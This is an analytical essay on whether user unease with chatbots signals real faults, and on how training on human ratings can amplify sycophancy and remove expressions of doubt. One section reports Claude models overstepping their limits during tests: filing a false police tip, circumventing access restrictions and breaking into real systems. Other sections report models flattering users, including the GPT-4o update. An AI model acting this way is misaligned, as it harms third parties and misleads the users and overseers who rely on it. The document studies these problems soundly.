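Most chatbots have no face, so the argument about training needs evidence from words, and there is little of it. Of the 53 studies in the review by Alipour and colleagues, 40 relied on what people could see, with or without sound, and none used text alone. The review covered only studies up to October 2024 that also measured trust or something close to it, so it may have missed some text-only studies.

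*Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (2024) reports an uncanny valley in text. More than 1,000 people tried to tell bots from humans in discussion threads and did badly. The researchers say they saw the effect both in how people perceived the posts and in how they identified them. But identification is weak evidence for eeriness, because a reader can decide that a bot wrote a post without finding it eerie.

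For *The Uncanny Valley*, a master's thesis at MIT, Kishnani (2025) had sixty people, mostly graduate students, each chat by text for five minutes with one of three partners. Two were versions of a GPT-4 model. The instructions for one began: "Converse like you are human but not quite. Be in the uncanny valley." The other had instructions to talk like a person who could eat, smell and breathe. The third partner was Kishnani herself. Participants did not know which partner they had. Afterwards, they filled in a standard questionnaire about robots, with scores from 1 to 5.

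| | Odd chatbot | Human-like chatbot | Kishnani |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 2.20 | 3.26 | 3.38 |
| Likeability | 3.37 | 4.07 | 4.13 |
| Perceived safety | 2.80 | 2.88 | 2.82 |
| Took the partner for a human | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

Kishnani concludes that the uncanny valley exists in text, but her figures do not support this, because likeability rises steadily with human-likeness. To find a valley, she would have needed a fourth partner that people thought less human than the odd chatbot but liked more. An ordinary, businesslike assistant might have worked. The questionnaire also has no measure of eeriness. The closest is perceived safety, which covers how comfortable people felt, and its scores are almost the same for all three partners.

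Another problem is that the odd chatbot had been instructed to be odd. It greeted one participant by wondering what strange thoughts they could exchange, and its conversations kept returning to existence and the cosmos. Participants called its language flowery and too formal, so they may have disliked it for being pretentious. Its behaviour also shows what the model produces when asked for the uncanny valley, which could be quite unlike the oddities of a chatbot meant to be helpful.

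Better-controlled experiments appeared in 2026. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026) had people chat with two versions of GPT-4, one instructed to sound anxious and the other calm. Participants knew both were AI. They then rated six statements, such as "I felt distant from them", and the researchers combined the ratings into an affiliation score from −2 to +2. Among the 89 people in the analysis, the calm version averaged 0.61 and the anxious one scored below zero. Participants who were more anxious themselves felt closer to the anxious version than others did, but this does not mean they preferred it to the calm one.

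In another of the experiments, 100 people chatted with two versions of GPT-4.1, one imitating their own personality and the other imitating the opposite personality. Sixty-four per cent felt closer to the version that resembled them. But that version also sent more positive messages, so some people may have felt closer to it for that reason instead.

Castiello and colleagues note that something like the uncanny valley would have been reasonable to expect, since people were talking to a program that pretended to have a personality. They did not see it, which is some evidence against Gray and Wegner's prediction about emotional chatbots. That evidence is limited because the researchers measured affiliation, and a person can enjoy a conversation that is also a little eerie. They also told people in the anxiety experiment that it was testing whether participants would get along with the AI if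 it were a real person. Participants who accepted that premise had agreed in advance to overlook what might have unsettled them.

An uncanny valley in text is therefore possible, but no one has demonstrated it. People do dislike some styles of chatbot conversation, and a developer can change those styles with a few lines of instructions.

### Two ways to remove a mismatch

A developer can fix a mismatch between a system's human and mechanical features by making the system either more human or more mechanical. Suppose a bank's telephone agent has a flat synthetic voice but chuckles and says "um". The bank could give it a natural voice, but then callers could no longer tell by listening that they were talking to a machine. If the bank removed the chuckles and "um"s instead, callers could tell more easily than before.

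Mori preferred robots that stop short of the uncanny valley. According to *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley* (MacDorman, 2025), he thought that androids could never become indistinguishable from people, and that only humanoid robots, which have a roughly human form but are plainly machines, could be appealing without the risk of being uncanny. Stein similarly suggested to Digital Trends that developers could make emotionally aware technology distinctively robotic.

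Mori was thinking of bodies, but a chatbot that communicates only in text can now seem human enough to get past the valley. In Kishnani's thesis, 6 of the 20 people who talked to the human-like chatbot thought their partner was human, compared with 8 of the 20 who talked to a real person. (The thesis's abstract gives the first figure as 40%, but its results give 30%.) With groups this small, a difference of two people could easily be chance, so a guess of "human" was almost no use for telling the chatbot from a person. Nobody mistook the odd chatbot for a human. The instructions that made the chatbot more likeable also removed the signs that it was a chatbot.

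Both chatbots ran on the same model, so users could have learned from the odd one's strangeness that it was a machine, but not that it was less capable. The second premise is that some unsettling cues are informative. There is evidence here that mismatch can reveal what kind of thing a system is, but much less evidence that it reveals how reliable the system is.

It is still useful to know whether one is talking to a person or a machine, because people who think they are talking to a person expect a person's abilities. A caller who takes the bank's agent for a human may assume that it will notice worry in her voice or remember her from last week. Alipour and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that overly human-like agents raise unrealistic expectations. If the agent can do these things, making it sound more human misleads the caller about what it is but not about what it can do.

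Sometimes the mismatch comes from a fault in the system. Kishnani suggests that discomfort is greater when an agent seems intelligent and sympathetic and then gives an incoherent reply. Fixing the incoherence would remove both the mismatch and the fault, but more graceful wording would remove the mismatch and leave the reply incoherent.

The explanations also disagree about whether making a system more human will reduce unease. If the unease comes from mismatch, a closer likeness should remove it. If it comes from a machine seeming to feel, more convincing emotion should make it worse for as long as users remember that they are dealing with a machine. Only users who forget this, or never knew it, would be at ease, because they would think they were dealing with a person and would expect feelings. On either explanation, making the system more plainly mechanical should reduce unease.

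Stein and Ohler's experiment points to a way of making an AI less creepy without changing the system. Their participants found the same scene less eerie when they believed that a person was in control or that the lines were scripted. A company could therefore play down how much of a conversation its software generates without a script. Its users would feel less uneasy because they knew less about what they were talking to.

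## When discomfort is evidence about a system

An android's odd face may show that it is a machine, but the discomfort it causes is a useful warning only if it is evidence of how the machine will behave. Whether it is depends on what causes the discomfort. An honest signal is an observable feature that stays correlated with a hidden property, so observers can use it to infer that property. Many features correlate with quality only until someone has a reason to fake them. Economists and biologists have described two conditions under which the correlation lasts.

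### What keeps a signal honest

The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 how cost can keep a signal reliable. In a simple version of his model, able workers produce 2 units and less able workers produce 1, and employers cannot tell them apart. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, y, and 1 to everyone else. Education does not make workers more productive in this model, but getting that amount costs y for less able workers and half as much for able ones.

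A less able worker ends up with 2 − y if he gets the education and 1 if he doesn't, so he is better off without it when y is more than 1. An able worker who gets it ends up with 2 − y/2, which is better than 1 when y is less than 2. Any requirement y between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups and makes the diploma an honest signal of ability.

The biologist Amotz Zahavi made a similar argument in 1975 about features such as the peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can manage to drag around. Many biologists doubted it until Alan Grafen worked out a mathematical model in 1990. In that model, the signal has to burden a weak animal more than a strong one, or else both will send it.

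A signal that takes little effort to produce can also be reliable if it is physically tied to what it indicates. A small stag cannot roar quite like a large one, because the sound depends on the length of his vocal tract.

Most of what makes a chatbot pleasant or creepy meets neither condition. A language model uses about the same amount of computation to write a reassuring sentence whether the sentence is true or false. A warm tone isn't tied to accuracy either, since a developer can add one with a few lines of instructions. A contract in which the developer promised to pay for any damage from wrong answers would be a costly signal, because the promise costs more when wrong answers are common, but it would not be part of the chatbot's manner.

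Inconsistency is better evidence of a fault, because the behavior that unsettles the user is part of the fault itself. If a chatbot gives two different answers to a question that has only one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, however nicely it phrases them. The same was true when Bing's chatbot urged Kevin Roose to leave his wife, since a search assistant that does this is malfunctioning. Consistency is weaker evidence that a chatbot is working properly, because a chatbot can give the same wrong answer every time.

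### An example with invented numbers

A cue can be useful without being accurate. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of systems have a hidden fault, and that users feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty systems and 30% of the sound ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a system is faulty if its user is uneasy:

P(fault given unease) = (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.30) ≈ 0.095

If a user feels uneasy, the probability of a fault thus rises from 5% to about 9.5%, and if the user feels calm, it falls to about 2.9%. Now suppose training makes every system more pleasant but repairs no faults, so that users feel uneasy about only 5% of faulty systems and 5% of sound ones. The table gives the results for 10,000 systems with one user each.

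| | Faulty systems | Sound systems | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, user uneasy | 300 | 2,850 | 9.5% |
| Before training, user calm | 200 | 6,650 | 2.9% |
| After training, user uneasy | 25 | 475 | 5% |
| After training, user calm | 475 | 9,025 | 5% |

After training, calm is no longer evidence about whether the system has a fault, so the chance of one stays at 5%. But a user who interprets calm the way they did before will still put it at 2.9%. Someone who knew what the training had done would return to 5%, losing some information but not being misled.

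The difference matters if it changes what the user does. Suppose checking a system means a loss of 4 units and always finds the fault, while missing a fault means a loss of 100. Before training, the user does best to check when uneasy and not when calm, and the average loss is about 3.3 units per system. If the user keeps this habit after training, the average rises to about 5. Checking every system would keep the loss at 4, so a little over half of the increase comes from misplaced confidence and the rest from the lost information.

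These sums leave out how unpleasant it is to feel uneasy, as 2,850 users did about sound systems. If each episode of unease were as bad as losing about 6.4 units, users would on average be no worse off after the training, even though it misled them. If the training also repaired enough systems to bring the fault rate down to 2.9%, calm users would be right to feel calm.

This argument assumes that unease is twice as common with faulty systems as with sound ones. If it were equally common with both, making systems pleasant would destroy no information about which ones are faulty. Nobody has measured these rates for real chatbots.

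### Why the feeling may be a poor detector

The real difference may well be small. In McAndrew and Koehnke's survey, the features people associated with creepy strangers included greasy hair and mental illness, neither of which is good evidence that a particular stranger means harm.

People are also bad at judging trustworthiness from faces. In 2013, the psychologist Nicholas Rule and colleagues published several studies in which people rated photographs. Raters judged corporate criminals to look as trustworthy as other executives, and military criminals as trustworthy as military heroes. The researchers also tempted students to cheat on a test, and ratings of the students' faces did not predict who cheated. Some other studies, in which strangers play games for money, have found that people do slightly better than chance.

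Hearing people speak helps only a little. Bond and DePaulo pooled the research on lie detection in 2006 and found that people distinguished lies from truths with about 54% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. But this research is about brief impressions of human beings, and someone who has used a chatbot for months has seen far more of its behaviour than anyone can see of a stranger's in a photograph.

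We should also expect false alarms if, as McAndrew and Koehnke suggest, creepiness errs on the side of caution. If overlooking an attacker is a hundred times worse than a false alarm, it makes sense to be alarmed whenever the chance of an attacker is above about 1%, and most of those alarms will be false. An alarm that is usually false can still be useful evidence. In the invented example, about 90% of the uneasy users had a sound system, but learning that a user was uneasy still nearly doubled the probability of a fault.

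Still, a sensitivity that suits dark alleys may be too high for chatbots. A wrong answer about a film's release date does little harm, so a user who stopped using the chatbot over a vague unease could easily lose more than she gained. The same sensitivity might be about right for a question about drug doses.

### Erratic answers, evasion and mimicry

Erratic behaviour is arguably the most informative cue, and researchers now have good measurements of it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used the results to calculate how often it would pass a whole group if passing meant answering each of the four questions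 correctly four times.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when all sixteen tries at a question had to be right. If errors fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all sixteen right only about 61% of the time. The errors must therefore cluster on particular questions.

Requiring consistency also widened the gap between models that had looked similar. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers and 29.4 points behind on sets of sixteen, with refusals accounting for about four of those points. So a user who found one model more erratic than another would have noticed a real difference between them. The gap would be narrower in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

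Users would find it hard to notice this inconsistency, though, because they rarely ask the same thing several times. Asking again would often not help, since about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try. Asking a similar question is no better, because when one of the twelve best models made a mistake in a group, it usually answered the other three questions correctly all six times. Asking another model can fail too. In one group, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes on the same variant.

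The wrong answers did not look especially strange either. About 40% of them were off by one or had a single wrong element. How difficult people find a task is also a bad guide to when to distrust a model. People struggled most with logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, but the models were weak at counting objects in pictures, which people find easy.

A few mistakes did leave a visible sign. In 132 cases, mostly from smaller models, the model made an error while carrying out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of these, it worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer. A reader would be right to feel uneasy at such a contradiction. Expressions of doubt might be another sign, but the researchers did not count how often the models also expressed doubt when they were right.

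Evasive answers are harder to interpret. A refusal shows that a rule or filter stopped the system from answering, but Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of its attempts at these questions even though every question was harmless. Similarly, Daniel inferred danger from the voice assistant's evasive reply, which showed only a gap in its script.

Mimicry can reveal something about the data a system has used. A machine that speaks in the voice of a child's mother must have had a recording of her, so Alejandro's dislike of the idea points to a fact his parents might want to know. A generic human voice reveals much less, because any company can buy one.

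### The false police tip

Neither view of creepiness fits a recent case of real misbehaviour well. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) lists four kinds: Claude had run commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. The company considered the real-world impact minimal.

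The best-documented case is a false tip to the police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through a test in which it had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a tip form. The model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and said it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields empty, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

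Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the page did not describe any perpetrator. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, and they then found it in the site's spam. They called the delay "unacceptable".

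The test was automated and the model was not talking to anyone, so no conversational cue could have warned a user. A police officer reading the tip would have found it calm and ordinary. The missing contact details might have raised a doubt, but many real witnesses prefer to stay anonymous. The officer could have spotted the other sign, the description that did not exist, only by comparing the message with the page.

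A user who had been present might have noticed even less, because the worse behaviour can make the conversation more pleasant. Fortune quotes Anthropic's explanation that most of the incidents were forms of "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Suppose someone asks for figures that are behind a paywall. A model that gets around the paywall delivers the figures, while one that stops has to give a disappointing reply that may sound evasive.

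Anthropic found its more serious incidents by searching records of what its models had done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude broke into real systems during security tests. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search left out some other runs with internet access. After the fourth turned up, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as web addresses and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. Ordinary users don't have these records, and the signs Anthropic searched for have nothing to do with an AI's tone.

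Even someone who watched every step of a run might see nothing wrong. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without its usual safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, an observer would have a 79% chance of seeing no such action in one run and about a 31% chance of seeing none in five independent runs. The model's unpredictability, which is what makes people uneasy, was only apparent to someone who compared many runs.

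So these incidents count against relying on discomfort to detect misbehaviour. They also don't support the claim that training had removed a warning, since there is no sign that a less polished Claude would have sounded stranger while filling in the form.

### Compassion and guilt

Reassuring cues raise the same problem as unsettling ones. In *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Joseph Masotti argues that displays of emotion are reliable evidence about people but not about machines. He imagines a driver whose car has broken down on a deserted road. One stranger smiles warmly and offers to help in a concerned tone, and another makes the same offer in a monotone with a blank face. The driver will be more likely to trust the first, and reasonably so, because people who show compassion usually care, and people who care usually try harder.

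Guilt works similarly. If a friend apologises for gossiping but shows no sign of feeling bad, the person she gossiped about will doubt that she means to stop.

Masotti then imagines Alan, who tells a chatbot called FriendGPT about his struggles with his mental health. The chatbot replies that hearing this hurts and that it will be there when he needs it. If a person said this, it would be decent evidence that they would support him later. Masotti assumes that FriendGPT feels no compassion that could make it keep the promise. Its owner can also change it or shut it down at any time. He calls this the Emotions-Trustworthiness Gap, because users rely on a connection between displayed emotion and trustworthiness that does not exist in the machine.

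People can fake compassion too, but Masotti replies that such manipulators are uncommon, and that if they were the norm, nobody would trust others because of the emotions they display. If most displays are sincere, that would explain how they can be informative even though people are so bad at catching liars. But a developer can give the same sympathetic phrases to a reliable chatbot and an unreliable one, and then the phrases cannot help anyone tell the two apart.

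He thinks trustworthiness requires more than reliability, honesty and good behaviour. He considers three theories of trust, which respectively require a trustworthy agent to act for the right reasons, respond to the fact that someone is relying on it, and share that person's values. He argues that most current AI systems fail all three requirements, as a calculator would. He accepts that FriendGPT might be reliable, but says its kind words are no evidence that it is.

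Whether they are evidence is partly an empirical question, and Masotti does not test it. Warmth might correlate with reliability, as polish does in the example from Jacovi and colleagues, but that correlation would be just as fragile.

The same reasoning applies to creepiness. A driver has some reason to be wary of the blank-faced stranger, but a monotone alone gives a user no such reason to be wary of a chatbot. Making the chatbot warmer would remove this unfounded wariness, but it could also lead the user to trust the chatbot without good reason.

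Masotti doubts that regularly reminding people that a chatbot has no feelings would solve the problem, because people treat machines socially even when they know better. In one study he cites, researchers spent about half an hour showing children how a robot called Cog worked, and within minutes the children were again treating it as a playmate. He is more hopeful about making a system's displays match its behaviour, so that a chatbot that promises support reliably provides it. That would make the display informative, but cultures differ in how they read emotions, and the owner could still close the service.

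### The dog that stops growling

Critics of training AI on human approval sometimes compare it to punishing a dog for growling. The dog learns to keep quiet but is as frightened or aggressive as before, so it may bite without warning. Breeders who select the calmest dogs over many generations get rid of the aggression along with the growling. The critics worry that training on human feedback works like the punishment, because the people who compare answers see only behaviour and will reward hiding a fault as readily as fixing it.

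The comparison assumes that odd phrasing in a chatbot goes with wrong answers as growling goes with biting. A growl and a bite often have the same cause, and owners know from long experience that one may follow the other. Nobody has shown such a link for chatbots, and many of the errors that Kelly and colleagues found were near misses. Growling is also a form of communication, and it is a useful warning partly because both animals can gain when it prevents a fight. A model's odd wording did not develop to warn anyone.

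Training also changes more in a model than punishment is usually thought to change in a dog. It adjusts the numbers that produce both the model's manner and its answers, so it could fix a fault, hide it or leave it alone. The argument about chatbots holds if the errors remain after the strangeness has gone, even if the model has nothing like a dog's remaining urge to bite.

The comparison fits best when we know that a cue accompanies a fault, as with the small models that worked out the right answer and then gave a different one. If developers trained such a model to leave out its working, the contradiction would no longer be visible, but the answer would still be wrong.

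## What training on human ratings rewards and removes

Training on human feedback can make a model's answers better or worse, depending on what people reward and which answers the model could already give.

### How training shifts a model's answers

In the last step of feedback training, the quantity to maximise is an answer's score, R, minus a penalty of λ × D for drifting from the starting model. Suppose training finds the best possible compromise between the two. Write p₀(y) for the chance that the starting model gives answer y to some question, and p(y) for the chance after training. Training then maximises

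Σ p(y)R(y) − λ Σ p(y) log(p(y)/p₀(y))

over all sets of chances that add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so R(y) − λ log(p(y)/p₀(y)) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging this, with t = 1/λ, gives

p_t(y) = p₀(y) exp(tR(y)) / Z_t

where Z_t is whatever number makes the chances add up to 1. A larger t means a weaker penalty and more pressure towards high scores. At t = 1, a one-point lead in score multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by about 2.7.

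Now take any feature f of an answer, such as its length or whether it is correct. Differentiating the average of f with respect to t gives

dE_t[f]/dt = E_t[fR] − E_t[f]E_t[R] = Cov_t(f, R)

This covariance is positive if, among the answers the model gives, those with more of the feature tend to score higher. Training can therefore strengthen a feature that nobody meant to reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a closely related result and applies it to models that agree with their users' mistakes.

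Suppose raters care about accuracy and comfort, so that R = aA + bC. Here A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, C is 1 for a smooth answer and 0 for a hedged one, and a and b are the weights raters give to each. The average accuracy then changes at the rate

dE[A]/dt = a Var(A) + b Cov(A, C)

The first term is never negative, so any weight on accuracy pushes accuracy up. Accuracy falls only if comfort and accuracy conflict strongly enough that Cov(A, C) is below −(a/b) Var(A).

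Suppose a = 1, b = 2 and t = 1, and the starting model is equally likely to give a hedged correct answer, a smooth wrong one or a smooth correct one, which score 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Training raises accuracy from 67% to about 76% and comfort from 67% to 91%, even though raters care twice as much about comfort. At the start the two terms cancel, and accuracy begins to rise only as hedged answers become rarer. If the smooth correct answer is unavailable, training still raises comfort, from 50% to 73%, but lowers accuracy from 50% to about 27%. The table also gives the accuracy if raters cannot recognise a correct answer, so that a = 0.

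| Answers the model can give | Before training | Raters reward accuracy and comfort | Raters reward only comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged correct, smooth wrong, smooth correct | 67% | 76% | 53% |
| Hedged correct, smooth wrong | 50% | 27% | 12% |

Comfort rises in every case, so a user cannot tell from a smoother manner whether accuracy has gone up or down.

The bottom row is more like a hard question. On an easy question, the starting model will often give the correct answer in confident wording, and training only has to make that answer more common. On a hard one, the model may rarely or never give that answer. The formula multiplies existing chances, so an answer that starts with no chance ends with none. Even a small chance may not be enough. If the smooth correct answer starts at 2% and the other two at 49% each, accuracy falls from 51% to 32%.

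Hard questions are also hard for raters, which moves the result towards the last column. A model could therefore become more accurate on most questions but less accurate on the hard ones, and a test of mostly easy questions would show only the improvement.

The formula simplifies real training. It treats each question separately, but a model uses the same network for all of them, so a habit of smooth wording that is rewarded on easy questions can spread to hard ones. Shapira and colleagues also assume unlimited comparisons and a perfect optimiser, which no developer has. And when training optimises strongly for the score, rare answers with extreme scores can push the model's behaviour in the opposite direction from the one the average scores suggest.

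### Do people reward a human manner?

In the example, comfort stands for whatever raters like apart from accuracy. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues make the natural assumption that this includes sounding human.

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), however, found in *HUMT DUMT* that preferred answers sounded less human than rejected ones, by between 1% and 4%, in all five collections of preferences they tested. Their measure of human-like tone, HumT, uses an older language model, GPT-2, to compare how likely a text is after "He said" or "She said" with how likely it is after "It said". "Hello!" gets a positive score, and a string of computer code gets a negative one. In the one collection they broke down by topic, the preferred answers sounded more human for greetings, but the difference was not statistically significant.

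These differences are small, and tone may not have caused them. In one pair, a user asks how to make a piece of code run asynchronously. One model offers to help, and the other explains how to do it. Almost anyone would choose the explanation, whatever they think of friendliness.

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on 500 pairs in which the preferred answer also sounded less human. People preferred the new model's answers for 40% of the prompts and the original model's for 36%, a difference that could easily be chance. Some liked the new answers because they were less wordy. One person disliked "the AI implying that it's sorry since they do not feel things". Others preferred the original because it was friendly and engaging.

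For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the model on preference pairs picked at random rather than for tone. It also ended up sounding less human than the original. This is better evidence about feedback training than the 40% and 36% figures, because training on ordinary preferences had this effect without anyone intending it. However, the result comes from only one small model, which was trained directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

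Chatbots still sound more human than ordinary web text, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to post-training as a whole. Benchmarks may be partly responsible. The chat section of RewardBench, a standard test, makes up a quarter of the overall score, and the answers that count as correct there sound more human than the others. A developer who aims for a high score will tend to favour openings like "Sure, I can help with that!"

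So feedback does not always make a model seem more human. If Gray and Wegner are right that machines are unnerving when they seem to feel, removing apologies and pleasantries could make a chatbot less eerie and more obviously a machine. That would be the opposite of what we would expect from the argument about training.

But Cheng and colleagues trained on human-like tone, which is not the same as creepiness. The studies of agreement and doubt discussed below did not train on creepiness ratings either, and possibly no study has. The claim that feedback training removes creepiness is an inference from other things people like and dislike in an answer.

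### Agreement

People may reward agreement more than a human manner. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study, found it in five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. For example, the assistants praised an argument more when told that the user liked it.

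To find out whether human ratings were responsible, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training and had GPT-4 describe each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic. A statistical model using these features predicted people's choices 71% of the time. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. But truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

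They also tested what happens when truth and agreement conflict. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, then compared answers that corrected the user with persuasive answers that agreed. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored agreement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored agreement higher 45% of the time. Human raters also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Their task was difficult because they could not look anything up and the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 attempts.

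Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic before that stage. When the researchers instead used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two kinds of sycophancy became less common.

Agreeing with a user is a fault only if the user's claim is wrong or needs qualifying. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta therefore used an AI model to grade both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They covered three collections of human comparisons between answers: Anthropic's, from crowdworkers; Chatbot Arena's, from visitors to a public website; and Community Alignment's, from people in five countries. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more, minus the percentage in which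 it agreed less.

| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |

Raters prefer agreement only weakly overall, and some of that preference is appropriate because it favours confirming true claims. But Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement most strongly on invalid claims about morals and relationships, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the answers that pushed back. What a model learns therefore depends heavily on whose ratings it is trained on. Even an appropriate preference for agreeing with correct users could teach a model to agree in general, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test this by training a model on these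 comparisons.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether such preferences change behaviour. They used prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a first answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers then used a reward model to pick the best of several fresh answers, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest, as the covariance formula predicts.

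The analysis also gives a reason to expect training to increase agreement with false claims more on hard questions. Under weak training pressure, the chance of agreeing changes at a rate of p(1 − p) times the gap in average score between answers that agree and answers that don't, where p is the chance that the starting model agrees. For the same gap, a model that agrees with a false claim half the time drifts about 25 times as fast as one that is sure of the facts and agrees only 1% of the time.

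Even when raters usually prefer agreement, the reward can favour correction on average, because strong disapproval of the worst flattery can outweigh a mild liking for the rest. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because the agreeing answer there endorses something dangerous. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the agreeing answer's reward is about 0.4 points higher in each of the nine pairs and about 4.6 points lower in the tenth, so correcting answers earn a slightly higher reward on average.

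Newer reward models still have the problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the leader on a standard benchmark, on questions that each could answer correctly. When the user added a wrong suggestion, the reward models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time. The researchers tried to remove the bias by deleting the part of a reward model's internal activity that tracked agreement, but this also made the model less likely to agree with users who were right.

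Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't necessarily help, because a judge that follows carelessly written principles can reintroduce the bias toward sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for 20 appealing values, such as empathy and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained on these instructions agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained to do the opposite. The researchers picked values that seemed likely to cause sycophancy, and values picked at random had effects in both directions.

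### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In terms of the formula, the company had raised the weight on comfort relative to everything else. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes OpenAI's earlier statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user who gives a flattering reply a thumbs-up does so before finding out whether the advice was good.

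This is an early explanation from the company responsible, and it includes no experiment that isolated the new reward. It also doesn't show that feedback training always produces flattery, because the earlier mix of rewards had kept flattery down.

The update's testing is more directly relevant to creepiness, because some expert testers felt a vague discomfort that reflected a real fault the ratings had missed. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but these testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' positive response, and later called that the wrong call.

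Still, the testers who felt that something was off were experienced model designers who had spent a lot of time with the model, so an ordinary user's unease might be less informative. Even they did not identify the fault as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The company also didn't say how often its testers had the same feeling about models that turned out to be fine, so the episode doesn't show how reliable the feeling is.

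### Expressions of doubt

Phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" can show users which answers to check. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic multiple-choice questions with four options. The models were right 53% of the time when they expressed certainty and 32% of the time when they expressed doubt. They were badly overconfident, but the answers they expressed doubt about were still more likely to be wrong. They seldom expressed doubt unless the researchers asked them to.

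The researchers then looked at human comparisons of texts that developers use to train reward models. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the texts that people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. If each comparison was between two texts, people rejected about 53% of the texts that expressed doubt. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so people seem to have preferred plain statements that expressed neither.

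This bias is small, and raters may have had a good reason for it. Zhou and colleagues did not hold answer quality fixed. If hedged answers are wrong more often, people who prefer correct answers will reject more hedged ones even if they don't mind hedging.

A reward model trained on such comparisons had a much stronger bias. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores correspond to a 99.7% chance that a person would choose a plain statement over an expression of doubt. That figure may be too high, because the researchers scored openings such as "I think it's" without an answer after them.

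They also compared versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 from different stages of training. The base and supervised fine-tuned versions expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback did the reverse. This fits the idea that feedback removes doubt, but the versions may have differed in other ways.

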